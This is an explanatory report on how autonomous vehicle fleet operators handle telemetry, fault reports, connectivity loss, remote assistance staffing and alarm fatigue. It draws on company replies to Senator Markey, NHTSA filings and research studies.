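A fleet operator receives vehicle data on three schedules. Telemetry arrives at fixed intervals and includes speed, battery charge, temperatures and tyre pressures. Because it arrives whether or not anything is wrong, staff can use it to spot slow changes, such as a tyre that loses a little air every day.

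Event-triggered reports include collision alerts as well as fault reports. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox described a separate system on its robotaxis that detects impacts and notifies remote staff so they can investigate. The recall concerned a defect that could make a robotaxi start moving from a stop after losing track of a person lying beside it. Zoox cited the impact alert as one reason the same risk did not exist at higher speeds, so its safety argument relied partly on the alert reaching remote staff.

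Detailed logs usually reach the operator last. Motional, for example, offloads all the trip data after each mission and uploads it to the cloud. Engineers can use these logs to find out why a lidar lost range, but the logs arrive too late to help anyone decide during the trip whether the car should continue.

Vehicles hold data back mainly to save bandwidth. If each of 3,000 vehicles sends one kilobyte of telemetry a second, the fleet produces about 260 gigabytes a day, which is manageable. One compressed video stream of 4 megabits a second is 500 times as large. If every vehicle sent video from just one camera all day, the fleet would produce about 130 terabytes, and a robotaxi has many cameras as well as lidars and radars.

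On-board computing is also limited because the same computers drive the vehicle and run the checks. Rudin and colleagues note that some measures need too much calculation, or produce too much data, to evaluate in real time. They suggest a parallel health monitor for slower problems, such as a sensor whose readings drift but stay within limits. The monitor could flag the sensor for recalibration between trips, and the operations centre could do part of the processing. Remote processing frees computing power on the vehicle, but it uses more bandwidth and stops if the connection is lost.

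When the signal is weak, the vehicle has to send even less data. At 100 kilobits a second, a one-kilobyte fault report takes less than a tenth of a second to send, a 200-kilobyte image takes 16 seconds, and one second of the video described above takes 40 seconds. The software should therefore send the text of the report first and add the image when capacity allows. Rudin and colleagues recommend several communication routes with different data loads, such as two mobile carriers or a cellular and a satellite link. On a weak backup route, the vehicle would send only basic telemetry while it tries to restore a better connection.

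Zoox's robotaxi has three cellular modems that copy data streams and balance them across the modems, according to the trade magazine EVMagz. If each modem independently lost 1% of its messages, all three copies of a message would be lost one time in a million. In a tunnel, however, all three modems are likely to lose their signal together. Rudin and colleagues suggest recording signal strength across the service area so that the route planner can avoid places with poor coverage. The resulting map would still miss temporary problems, such as a large crowd overloading the local network.

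### Heartbeats and false alarms

Heartbeats let the operator detect a crashed main computer, because the server can raise an alarm when one doesn't arrive on schedule. Mobile networks lose some messages even when nothing is wrong with the vehicle, so the server should wait for several consecutive misses before raising the alarm. Requiring more misses reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

Suppose 3,000 vehicles run all day and send one heartbeat a second, the network loses 1% of the heartbeats at random, and the server raises an alarm after *k* consecutive misses:

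False alarms per day ≈ vehicles × heartbeats per vehicle per day × (loss rate)^*k*

The fleet sends 3,000 × 86,400 heartbeats a day, or about 259 million. With *k* = 3, the chance of three misses in a row is one in a million, which gives roughly 260 false alarms a day. With *k* = 5, the chance of five misses in a row is one in ten billion, which gives about one false alarm every 39 days.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second, so the two extra seconds add about 28 metres. By the fifth miss, the car is about 70 metres from where it sent its last successful heartbeat. If the server allows each message a further 0.7 seconds to arrive, the distance is nearly 80 metres. A truck at 75 mph would travel about 170 metres in five seconds.

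In real networks, losses cluster in tunnels, underground car parks and gaps between masts, which undermines a calculation that assumes random loss. If every vehicle in the example also drives through one ten-second gap a day, its average loss rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points. But each gap blocks ten heartbeats in a row, so the operator receives 3,000 false alarms a day whether *k* is three or five. Raising *k* above ten would remove them, but a car at 50 km/h would then travel about 150 metres before the alarm. A better solution is to vary the threshold by place, so that the server waits longer for a car that has just entered a known tunnel.

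When a vehicle stops reporting, its silence doesn't show what has failed. The cause may be a crashed computer, a broken modem, a fault at the carrier or a problem in the operator's own server. A crashed computer is far more urgent than a signal lost in a tunnel. Staff can check the vehicle's last telemetry and the state of nearby vehicles for clues. If ten cars on the same carrier go silent in one district, the network is the likely cause, but if only one goes silent while the other nine still respond, that car needs closer attention. A second transmitter with its own battery could report that the main computer had stopped.

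Heartbeats need to travel in both directions. The vehicle can start its own response to a lost link only if it detects that messages from the server have stopped. If only the link from the vehicle to the server works, staff see an apparently normal vehicle that cannot receive their instructions.

### How long messages take

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for the average and worst-case delay between their vehicles and their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, gave no figure and argued that Aurora's trucks stay safe even if no specialist responds. Motional, Tesla and Zoox also gave no figure. The senator's office published all seven replies in one file.

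In its reply, Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities, gave a usual range of 100 to 140 milliseconds to its centre in Michigan. Nuro, a Californian developer of driving software, reported a total delay of a few hundred milliseconds. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the companies measured or described different things. None of the companies gave a worst case, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest half of the messages took, which are likely to include those from places with a weak signal.

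All the figures concern remote assistance, and the companies published no measurements for fault reports. A fault report is much smaller than a video stream, so it may arrive sooner. The closest figure is Waymo's design target of about 100 milliseconds for a collision alert to reach staff.

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250. The operator usually adds much more delay than transmission does. Waymo reported that help requests were answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission both ways. If the total were five seconds, two trips of 250 milliseconds would account for a tenth of it.

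The difference between Waymo's two medians became part of a dispute over its staff in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office argued that greater distance raises the risk of communication lags and disruptions. Waymo replied that distance through the network matters more than physical distance, noting that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart yet have the same delay. Light needs about 8 milliseconds to cover 1,000 miles (1,600 km) of optical fibre, so that comparison would hardly show an effect of distance. The Philippines are roughly 12,000 km from Waymo's cities in the western United States. Light takes about 60 milliseconds to cover that distance in fibre, more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds. Distance therefore adds delay, but a tenth of a second matters little to someone who needs several seconds to read a report and decide what to do. The risk of disruption is a stronger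 objection, because a longer route depends on more equipment that can fail. Waymo partly addresses this risk by spreading its staff over four sites and reassigning work automatically if one has an outage.

### What vehicles do without a connection

The companies' replies to the senator also describe what happens when the link or the human response fails:

| Company | If the link fails | If staff don't respond or can't help |
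|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over | The ADS continues to make its own decisions and resolves most requests before an answer arrives |
| Zoox | The robotaxi can drive without the link and pull over by itself | The ADS rejects outdated guidance that conflicts with current conditions |
| Motional | The car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre | The car stays stopped, and the company may send field staff |
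| Nuro | The vehicle comes to a safe state after a total loss of connection | Not stated |
| Aurora | The company has backup plans for network disruptions, and the truck can operate safely without remote staff | The truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |

All five designs are meant to keep the vehicle safe without a remote person, but the companies differ on whether a lost connection should end the trip. Motional stops the car as a precaution and because it wants to know the state of its fleet. Nuro also specifies a safe state. Zoox described what its vehicle can do but not when it would stop, and Aurora's answer is mostly about specialists who don't respond.

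None of the companies said how long a connection has to be down before the vehicle reacts, although this delay largely determines how often vehicles stop. If each vehicle in a fleet of 3,000 lost its connection for ten seconds once a day, a five-second delay would cause 3,000 unnecessary stops a day, many of them in tunnels or other awkward places, while a 30-second delay would cause none. During those 30 seconds a vehicle can still detect and respond to its own faults, but staff can't see a new warning, speak to a passenger or recall the vehicle.

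A lost link can also strand a vehicle that has already stopped. An Aurora truck that needs a remote specialist's approval to set off again has to wait for the connection to return, even if its fault has cleared. Rudin and colleagues recommend that operators place recovery crews in key areas and write procedures for sending them to vehicles that have lost contact.

Tesla's system depends more on the connection because its staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Before the car accepts their commands, the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health. These precautions are sensible, but they may rule out remote driving for a car with a serious fault, which is one of the cars that most need to be moved.

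An operator can also include these failures in its estimate of overall risk. The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox does this for mistakes by remote staff and failures of their tools. An operator that treats such failures as independent will underestimate the risk, because poor coverage can delay both a fault report and the staff's response.

### Forged and suppressed reports

An attacker who can imitate a vehicle could send the operator false fault reports. A single report of failed brakes might lead the operator to take a working car off the road. Thousands of them could lead staff to ground the fleet or miss a genuine warning. False reports that a defective car is working properly might be worse, because the car would stay in service.

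Operators protect the link with encryption, which prevents outsiders from reading the data, and authentication, which confirms who sent it. May Mobility requires mutual TLS, a two-way version of the method that secures websites. The vehicle and the server each hold a secret key and a certificate that links the key to its holder's identity. When they connect, each proves it has its key, and they agree on temporary keys for the session. The sender uses these temporary keys to encrypt each message and add a short code calculated from its contents, so the receiver can detect and reject altered messages.

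May Mobility also blocks expired commands. This protects against ordinary delays as well as attacks, since permission to drive on may be dangerous a minute later if someone has stepped in front of the car. Waymo encrypts all communication between its vehicles and its support systems over a mutually authenticated connection. Zoox uses a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join. To protect staff accounts, Waymo and Tesla require a physical security device for logging in.

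Interiano instead emphasised that nobody can control the steering, brakes or accelerator of an Aurora truck remotely, and that the truck would not accept an unsafe recommendation. This limits the harm from a forged instruction, but a forged report could still lead staff to make a bad decision about a sound truck. Aurora therefore also trains its fleet managers and remote specialists to notice irregularities in the trucks' behaviour and escalate them.

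Suppressing a report can be easier than forging one, because an attacker can jam an encrypted radio link without the key. If an attacker blocks everything, the missing heartbeats will eventually raise an alarm. Blocking selected messages is harder to notice, unless the vehicle numbers its messages and the server checks for gaps. If vehicles are set to stop whenever the link fails, an attacker could also use jamming to halt them in traffic. A vehicle that continues without a link is harder to stop this way, but it might keep driving with a slowly worsening fault that staff would have acted on.

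Tesla has certified its security framework to ISO 21434, and Motional uses relevant parts of the standard. It sets out how a company should manage cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's lifetime, so following it doesn't prove that a particular link is secure. Even over a secure link, malicious software that takes over the computer writing the reports can send false ones with a valid key, and the server will accept them. An operator may then discover the problem only by comparing the reports with data from an independent computer on the vehicle, or by inspecting the vehicle.

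## What staff in the operations centre do with a report

By the time a fault report appears in the operations centre, the vehicle has usually started its own response. Staff have to judge whether that response is enough, whether the trip can go on and whom they need to tell. In a small company one person may do all of this. Larger centres divide the work among people with different screens and powers, so they may pass a report on several times before anybody acts on it.

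### Who does what

Rudin and colleagues distinguish several jobs. Fleet monitors watch dashboards covering all the vehicles, while remote assistants deal with individual vehicles and can send them advice. Rider support staff talk to passengers and sometimes to police officers or firefighters beside the car. An incident team coordinates the response to crashes, system failures and medical emergencies.

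Rudin and colleagues recommend a triage desk for the incident team, like those in computer security centres. Its staff would receive every report, settle the minor ones and pass the serious ones to more senior colleagues. Reports come from passengers and passers-by as well as from vehicles, and a caller who has seen smoke coming from a wheel may be reporting a fault that no sensor has detected. Staff would rank cases by impact and by how easily the company can recover from them, instead of taking them in order of arrival. They would also separate precursors, which suggest that an incident may happen, from indicators, which suggest that one has already begun. A weak lidar is a precursor, so a report of one may wait a long time behind collision alerts on a busy evening.

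The centre's manager or the shift leaders can usually order immediate measures, such as keeping all cars out of a flooded street. Grounding the fleet for longer may need approval from the company's leadership. At Cruise, that decision went to the chief executive and chief operating officer.

Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, distinguish more sharply between overseeing a fleet and helping a vehicle. They collected tasks from 21 publications and assigned them to two roles. The fleet manager watches all the vehicles, receives their error messages and hands over any task that involves driving or advice. The remote operator works with one vehicle at a time, studies its video, data and map, and makes the safety-critical decisions. They separated the roles because one person can hardly follow a whole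 fleet and understand a particular street at the same time. If remote help fails, a field operator goes to the vehicle.

This arrangement is awkward for faults because the fleet manager sees the error message first but isn't supposed to make safety-critical decisions, such as whether a car with a weak lidar may finish its trip. Wolf and colleagues consider letting the fleet manager order an immediate stop, since that takes little time, but they doubt that someone who has been watching the whole fleet knows enough about the car's surroundings.

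They also sequence the remote operator's tasks. In normal service the car drives unmonitored and sends only status data. If the fleet manager notices an odd value that the car has not reported, a remote operator connects and watches the car drive. Either the operator or the ADS can then start a minimal risk manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the operator can let it continue on its own path, give it a different manoeuvre or switch the ADS off. If there is a technical defect, switching the ADS off may be the only option, and the fleet manager then sends somebody to the car.

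The sequence comes from the literature and from discussions among experts, and Wolf and colleagues want trials on real roads to validate it. They assume that every minimal risk manoeuvre ends safely, but one may not if the car has a serious fault. The operator would then need a separate emergency stop that overrides the automated driving system (ADS).

### A weak lidar in four steps

Rudin and colleagues divide a remote intervention into four steps: detection, transition, intervention and communication with passengers. Most of their examples are help requests, but the steps also apply to the robotaxi whose roof lidar has lost range.

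A check on the car detects when the lidar's range falls below its limit. Rudin and colleagues want alerts to reach staff by several separate routes. They cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, in which flight-control software acted on false data from a single sensor. They also suggest that staff check each vehicle from time to time, as pilots check an autopilot. Someone comparing the lidar image with the camera picture might notice that distant cars are missing from the lidar image, even though the automatic check still passes.

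When a car passes a problem to a remote assistant, it raises an alert and sends details. The assistant needs the important facts in a single window, with a plain description of the problem. "Roof lidar, range below limit, speed reduced" is more useful than a five-digit code. Aircraft displays show the matching checklist next to an error, and Rudin and colleagues recommend that operations centres do the same, in case the assistant can't recall the procedure.

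Staff could let the car finish its trip, send it to the depot or tell it to stop. Rudin and colleagues also describe a "soft stop", in which the vehicle slows down gradually while a person works out what to do. If no answer comes in time, the vehicle pulls over. They propose this for an unknown object on a highway, but it would also suit a car with a weak lidar. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 12 metres from 30 km/h, so a lidar with a shorter range may still detect obstacles far enough ahead at the lower speed.

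The screen also has to show whether the car can currently accept advice and whether it is following any earlier advice. Otherwise an assistant may assume the earlier advice was lost and send new advice that conflicts with it.

Staff communicate with passengers last, although a passenger may notice the lower speed before anyone explains it. Rudin and colleagues suggest a dashboard shared by remote assistance and rider support, so that rider support can call the passenger without first asking a colleague what is wrong. At some companies, the two teams can't do each other's jobs. Motional's assistants have no access to the cabin's cameras or sound, according to its reply to Senator Markey, so someone else has to speak to the passenger. Tesla's remote operators can talk to riders themselves.

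With an urgent fault, the order changes, because the car has to stop before an assistant can make sense of the situation.

### Approval, input and request

Rudin and colleagues sort remote assistance into three kinds of interaction, two of which are approvals and inputs. In an approval, the vehicle proposes one or more actions and a person confirms or selects one. An Aurora truck that has stopped for a fault needs an approval before it can set off again. In an input, the person supplies the answer, for example by drawing a path to a safer parking place. The vehicle still has to check whether it can follow the path safely.

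Staff initiate a request, without a prompt from the vehicle, when somebody wants it to stop, change its destination or avoid an area. Faults that a car has not detected require this kind of request. For example, ten cars with the same software version might report odd brake temperatures that are each within limits. None of the cars would send an alert, so a fleet monitor who noticed the pattern would have to initiate a request.

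Developers told Rudin and colleagues that their vehicles ask for assistance and act on it only when fully stopped. But an order to stop has to reach a moving vehicle, so Rudin and colleagues advise companies to plan for sending remote instructions to moving vehicles too.

A centre also has to decide who deals with which vehicle. Each assistant can monitor a fixed set of vehicles and answer all their requests, or requests can enter a queue, where the next free assistant takes the first one. An assistant who has followed a car all morning may remember that its lidar gave a brief warning at nine o'clock. One who gets the same car from a queue at noon knows only what the screen shows, so the screen should include the car's recent faults. When requests are rare, a queue uses working time better because nobody has to wait for a particular vehicle to need help. Some centres could combine the two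 by giving a small team its own set of vehicles and its own queue.

Staff-initiated requests don't fit into either system, because the vehicle sends no message to alert an assistant. Rudin and colleagues expect a separate team or process to look for vehicles that need assistance.

### How much authority remote staff have

The seven companies that replied to Senator Markey in February and March 2026 give their remote staff different powers:

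| Company | When remote staff get involved | What they can do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | When a car asks; they do not passively watch vehicles | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, but a 2 mph (3 km/h) tool exists for clearing a traffic lane |
| Zoox | When a robotaxi asks, though the team "monitors" the fleet | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No |
| Aurora | When a truck asks | Give information and advice | No |
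| May Mobility | When a vehicle proposes a choice outside its approved behaviour | Approve the choice or suggest another | No |
| Motional | Usually when a car asks | Approve plans, suggest paths, direct a car to move or stop | No |
| Nuro | When a vehicle meets an unclear situation | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Tesla | When a car or rider asks | Move the car a short distance, lock doors, change the destination, reboot systems | Up to 10 mph (16 km/h), as a last resort |

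At all the companies except Tesla, the ADS makes the final decision on how to carry out advice and can refuse it. This protects the vehicle from an assistant's mistakes, but it helps less if the ADS is itself wrong about the vehicle's condition, as the Cruise car was when it pulled over with a woman underneath.

Waymo was the most explicit about not watching its cars. In its reply, the head of operations contrasted remote assistants with aircraft dispatchers, who he said are responsible for monitoring a flight and "mechanical oversight" throughout the journey. Waymo's assistants answer a question and return to a general pool. Each may handle only the kinds of request they are certified for, from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, the police and towing.

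The case for this design is that people are poor at watching for rare events and don't need to watch a car constantly if it can send a request for help. The case against it is that a car won't send a request about a fault it hasn't detected. Waymo may have other staff or software that monitor the mechanical state of its fleet, but its reply covered only remote assistance. None of the seven companies said who reads a report about a weak lidar, or what that person is allowed to decide.

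Zoox's wording is less clear. The company wrote that its remote team monitors the robotaxis, but also that team members are not "in the loop" until a robotaxi sends a request. "Monitors" could mean that staff follow the condition of every vehicle, or only that the vehicles appear on a map.

Waymo's 2 mph tool is for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. If the car moves at 15 degrees to the road, it travels about 14 metres to cross a lane 3.7 metres wide, which takes 16 seconds at 2 mph. The tool could help after a fault that leaves the motors and steering working but stops the software from planning a path. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

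Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but Developments Today's *New federal filings shed light on robotaxi incidents*, which retells a Wired article, describes the tool as remote driving. A person who starts a car moving at a fixed angle does less than a driver, but considerably more than someone who confirms that an object is an empty bag.

The reboot command in Tesla's list is the only remedy in the seven replies that acts on the vehicle's own systems. A reboot can get a frozen computer working again without a visit from a technician, but it can't repair a loose connector. The connector may work for an hour after the restart and then fail again, so staff should treat a car that needs repeated reboots as defective.

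Remote driving is Tesla's last step in escalation. An operator can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph. Tesla sees the benefit as being able to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a field crew or the emergency services. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 10 mph travels 6.7 metres before the brakes engage, compared with 1.3 metres at 2 mph. Delay in the data link adds to both distances.

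### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported at least three crashes in which someone was driving remotely. It did so in filings under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which covers the reporting of incidents involving automated driving systems. Until spring 2026, Tesla redacted the descriptions of all its crashes, and it was the only operator of such systems to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

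In the first crash, in July 2025, a Tesla had stopped on a street in Austin and would not move. The safety monitor in the passenger seat asked the remote team for help. According to the filing quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the remote operator took control, "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned left. The car went up the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h). Developments Today reports that the monitor suffered minor injuries but did not go to hospital.

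The second crash, also in Austin, followed a similar request in January 2026. The remote driver steered the car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h) and damaged its front left wing and tyre. Nobody was hurt, and neither car was carrying a paying passenger.

The third crash happened in Houston, where a car under remote control hit a stump at 2 mph. ArenaEV said that nobody was hurt, that the only damage was a scraped bumper, and that this was the first of 22 Tesla reports to list the driver as remote. Tesla must therefore have entered something else for the two Austin crashes, so a search of the data for remote drivers would miss them.

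All three cars hit stationary objects, so the crashes weren't caused by another road user moving unexpectedly. The speed limit probably kept the damage small. The remote operators may have had a poor view, misjudged the car's width or been delayed by the data link, but the published descriptions aren't detailed enough to tell which. Three out of 22 is a noticeable share, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often a remote-driving session ends in a crash without knowing the number of sessions.

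EVWire, which collected the 17 crash descriptions up to March 2026, gives an average speed of 5.9 mph and lists several cases in which a scooter, bus or other vehicle hit a stopped Tesla. Electrek concluded that the automated system wasn't at fault in most of the crashes.

Tesla answered Senator Markey on 26 March 2026, after the two Austin crashes. He had asked about every crash in which remote staff played a part. Tesla did not address that question and said that some of his questions touched on trade secrets. Waymo and May Mobility also treated the information as confidential. Motional said its remote staff had not contributed to any crash or near miss.

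These operators were helping cars navigate, so the crashes are only indirect evidence about faulty cars. Moving a faulty car could be harder because the operator may have to work without the failed sensor, although Tesla's health check should rule out the worst cases.

### How quickly a person grasps a remote scene

A remote assistant who opens an alert has to find out where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and what has gone wrong. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Wolf and colleagues note that companies still have to define and test how fast a remote operator must respond, and much of the evidence comes from drivers and pilots.

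Rudin and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of drivers who had to take over from an automated system in their own car. The time from the alert to the driver taking control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across the studies, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Heavier traffic and more complex situations also slowed drivers, because they had to look around first.

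These figures are a poor guide to how long a remote assistant needs. The drivers were already sitting in the car, could feel it move and had seen the road, whereas an assistant who takes a vehicle from a queue has none of this information at the start. The measured time also ended when the driver took control, which people can do before they understand what is happening. However, a remote assistant can usually let the vehicle stop first and then take more time. Rudin and colleagues suggest using the driver data as a baseline for future experiments with remote staff.

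Schrank, Walocha, Brandenburg and Oehl designed a remote workplace with six monitors in two rows and a touchscreen, and evaluated its effect on performance, workload and situation awareness. The top row shows live video from the vehicle. The bottom row has one screen for the technical condition, position and schedule of the vehicles, one for incoming requests and one for the map. The assistant uses the touchscreen to set waypoints or draw a path.

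Rudin and colleagues report that simple tasks caused little workload and complex ones much more. A second task slowed people down because it competed for the same attention, and situation awareness fell as mental load rose, even in well-practised routine work. Schrank and colleagues therefore advise centres to start assistants on a few tasks and add others gradually. This is a reason not to simply give assistants the fleet's warning lights to watch between requests. A fault is also easy to overlook in this design, because four of the seven screens show the road or the map and only one includes the technical condition.

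Some tasks interfere with each other less than others do. According to research that Rudin and colleagues cite, a person's capacity for visual work can recover while they listen and speak. An assistant who has studied camera images for several minutes might therefore cope better with a phone call to a garage than with another dashboard.

Another way to help staff is to warn them earlier. Hoffman, Perret and Zeghal tested this with pilots in a flight simulator. The system warned the pilots either six or ten minutes before a conflict with another aircraft, and they resolved every conflict comfortably at both settings. They preferred ten minutes because they could watch for up to four minutes to see whether the other aircraft would give way and still have time to react. Six minutes felt too short to them, although they could change course in less than a minute. The researchers warned that longer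 warning times produce more false alarms and shorter ones lead to less efficient manoeuvres.

Staff can rarely get minutes of warning about street traffic, but they can about a fault that develops slowly. Software could warn them when a lidar's range has been falling for three days and will probably reach its limit on the fourth. As in the simulator, earlier warnings are less certain, and some of the lidars would turn out to have just been dirty.

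### Alarm fatigue and missed alerts

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly to alerts, or to stop responding, after many of them have proved false or unimportant. It can develop even when there are few alerts a day. The invented fleet of 3,000 vehicles used earlier had only six false alarms a day, but that was ten for every real fault, so only one alert in eleven was real. If staff came to act on only that share of alerts, and picked them without checking, they would miss ten out of eleven real faults. Most people would do better by reading each alert first, but only if the text helps them tell a real fault from a false one.

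Too many alerts at once cause a different problem. If a loose power connector shuts down a lidar, two cameras and a cleaning pump, each may trigger its own check, and several programs may report missing data. The assistant then receives a dozen messages about one fault. Something similar happened in the cockpits of the two airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Rudin and colleagues cite the final report's finding that alerts and indicators spread across the cockpit added to the crews' workload and made it harder for them to react correctly in time.

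Software can reduce the number of alerts staff see at once by grouping those that come from one vehicle within a few seconds and showing the most likely cause first. But grouping may hide a separate fault. If a brake sensor fails just after the lidar loses power, staff might find out only when they open the full list.

Rudin and colleagues advise against giving operators unfiltered data, since people who see too much of it either overlook important details or pick something arbitrarily. But with a filter, whoever sets the thresholds decides which alerts operators see. An operator could limit the harm from poorly set thresholds by keeping the suppressed alerts and regularly comparing them with what technicians find in the garage.

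Quiet shifts are also risky. People who watch a system for hours with few breaks or changes get worse at it, and Rudin and colleagues note that a well-designed secondary task can help. Whether a second task helps people or slows them down depends mainly on how busy they already are, so a centre might give monitors extra work at four in the morning and take it away during the evening rush.

Shift lengths and break rules differ between companies. According to the replies to Senator Markey, Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts by day or night, three or four days in a row. Waymo's shifts typically last nine hours, and its assistants can log out for a break whenever they are tired. At Tesla, a shift includes about 7.5 hours of active work, and software monitors staff for signs of inattention. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies published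 data on how these rules affect missed requests or errors, so it is unclear whether longer shifts lead to more of either.

Sometimes staff miss information because nobody alerts them to it. On the night of the Cruise crash, the full video was ready for more than four hours before staff received a notification. A centre can guard against both problems by requiring somebody to acknowledge each serious alert and passing it to a supervisor if nobody does so within a set time.

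### Twenty hazard scenarios from California

In *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked systematically for such weak points. They modelled a round-the-clock ride-hailing service with 100 to 300 driverless vehicles. Its operations centre has safety operators, who supervise the vehicles, and service operators, who look after passengers. A separate maintenance centre inspects and repairs the cars.

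The researchers first listed what the vehicles and the two centres have to do in each phase of operation, such as driving to a pick-up without passengers. They then drew the possible sequences of events and used fault trees to trace each bad outcome back to the failures that could cause it. They used other methods to cover interactions in which an action is unsafe because it happens at the wrong time or is based on wrong information. They identified 20 hazard scenarios caused by system failures, human errors and unsafe interactions, and rated their severity, controllability and relative frequency on qualitative scales.

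One of the fault trees deals with an operations centre that fails to detect a vehicle's need for a fallback, such as a safe stop. The principle is easy to apply to a fault that the car has missed. It stays hidden only if the car's own checks miss it and the people watching the telemetry miss it too:

Faults missed by both = faults × (1 − DC) × (1 − *m*)

DC is again the diagnostic coverage of the car's checks, and *m* is the share of the remaining faults that staff notice. The invented fleet had 219 relevant faults a year. With 90% coverage, the cars miss about 22 of them, and if staff notice half of these, 11 stay hidden. But staff mostly see data from the same sensors and software that missed the fault. If they notice only one in twenty as a result, 21 stay hidden, and remote monitoring catches only about one fault a year. Remote monitoring is therefore most useful when it uses information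 that the car's checks don't use, such as comparisons with other cars or calls from the public.

Ma and colleagues concluded that remote supervisors will be crucial to safety when there is no safety driver on board. In their model, staff monitor the vehicles continuously and can override their decisions, for example by ordering a safe stop. Waymo's assistants do neither, and the company treats the ADS's ability to reject advice as a basic part of its safety design. An override helps when the ADS misjudges the car's condition and the person is right, while a refusal helps in the opposite case. Ma and colleagues' analysis is qualitative and describes a model fleet rather than measured failures, so it can't show which case is more common.

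The researchers derived more than 60 countermeasures from the 20 scenarios and ranked them by their effect on safety and the resources they need. The top priorities include training remote supervisors to monitor vehicles and intervene, giving them suitable working conditions, managing organisational changes carefully, and enforcing rules on connectivity and dispatching. Ma and colleagues suggest that a fleet operator set its own, narrower operating limits, so that vehicles stay where passengers can always reach the centre.

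They also questioned whether fleet operators know enough about the vehicles they buy. In their model, one company develops the ADS and another operates the service. The developer knows what a fault code means and how its threshold was chosen, but the person who has to decide what to do about the car works for the operator.

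## When many vehicles need help at once

A fleet can manage with few remote staff if its vehicles need help one at a time. When one car stops at unmapped roadworks and another later reports a weak lidar, the same assistant can deal with both in turn. But a power cut or a faulty software release can leave hundreds of vehicles needing help within minutes, and a team that had spare capacity an hour earlier falls behind.

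### What a staffing ratio measures

In its reply to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026, Waymo said about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about every 43 vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) counts its Event Response Team among the 70. The fleet has since grown to about 4,000, but Waymo does not seem to have published a newer staffing figure. If the number of agents has stayed the same, there is now one for about every 57 vehicles.

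Waymo plans its staffing from records of how often cars ask for help in each city and at each time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. It expects requests to grow more slowly than mileage because the software keeps improving. This planning works well if a request from one car doesn't make a request from another more likely, because chance variations then largely cancel out. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help about once an hour, the centre receives an average of 17 requests a minute and very rarely more than 30. The relative variation shrinks as the fleet grows, so a large operator needs less spare capacity per vehicle than a small one.

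An average can also hide requests that come in clusters. One fleet might send ten requests every day, and another might send none for 364 days and 3,650 on a single night. Both average ten a day over the year, but one person could look after the first fleet, while the second would need a large team for that one night.

The ratio of vehicles to staff is a poor measure of workload even on an ordinary day, because workload depends on how many of the vehicles are on the road, how often they request help, how long each request takes to answer, and how many agents have the right certificate to answer it. A commentator in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) nevertheless took Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input.

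That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the ratio. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If a request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The cars may request help far less often than that, but Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell how busy the 70 agents are.

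These figures cover help requests only, and none of the seven companies that replied to the senator said how many people deal with fault reports.

### A queue of 1,000 vehicles

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a team with plenty of spare capacity can fall behind. Suppose 70 assistants support 1,000 vehicles and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. This is a finite-source queue, because only these 1,000 vehicles can send requests and a vehicle already waiting doesn't send another.

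On an ordinary day, each vehicle asks about once an hour. The number of busy assistants is then on average:

1,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 8

If requests were independent, the chance that all 70 assistants would be busy at a given moment would be about one in 10³⁹. That figure should not reassure operators, because the calculation leaves out events that make many cars request help at once.

Now suppose that the traffic lights fail across the city, and each vehicle asks again four minutes after its last answer. If assistants responded immediately, every vehicle would send a request every 270 seconds, made up of 240 seconds of driving and 30 seconds of help. That would keep 1,000 × 30 / 270, or about 111, assistants busy. The centre has only 70, so all of them work without a pause and a queue forms. To answer each of the 1,000 vehicles once, they need:

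1,000 × 30 / 70 ≈ 429 seconds

A vehicle spends 240 of those seconds driving. The rest is the response time, from sending the request to receiving the answer:

Response time = 1,000 × 30 / 70 − 240 ≈ 189 seconds

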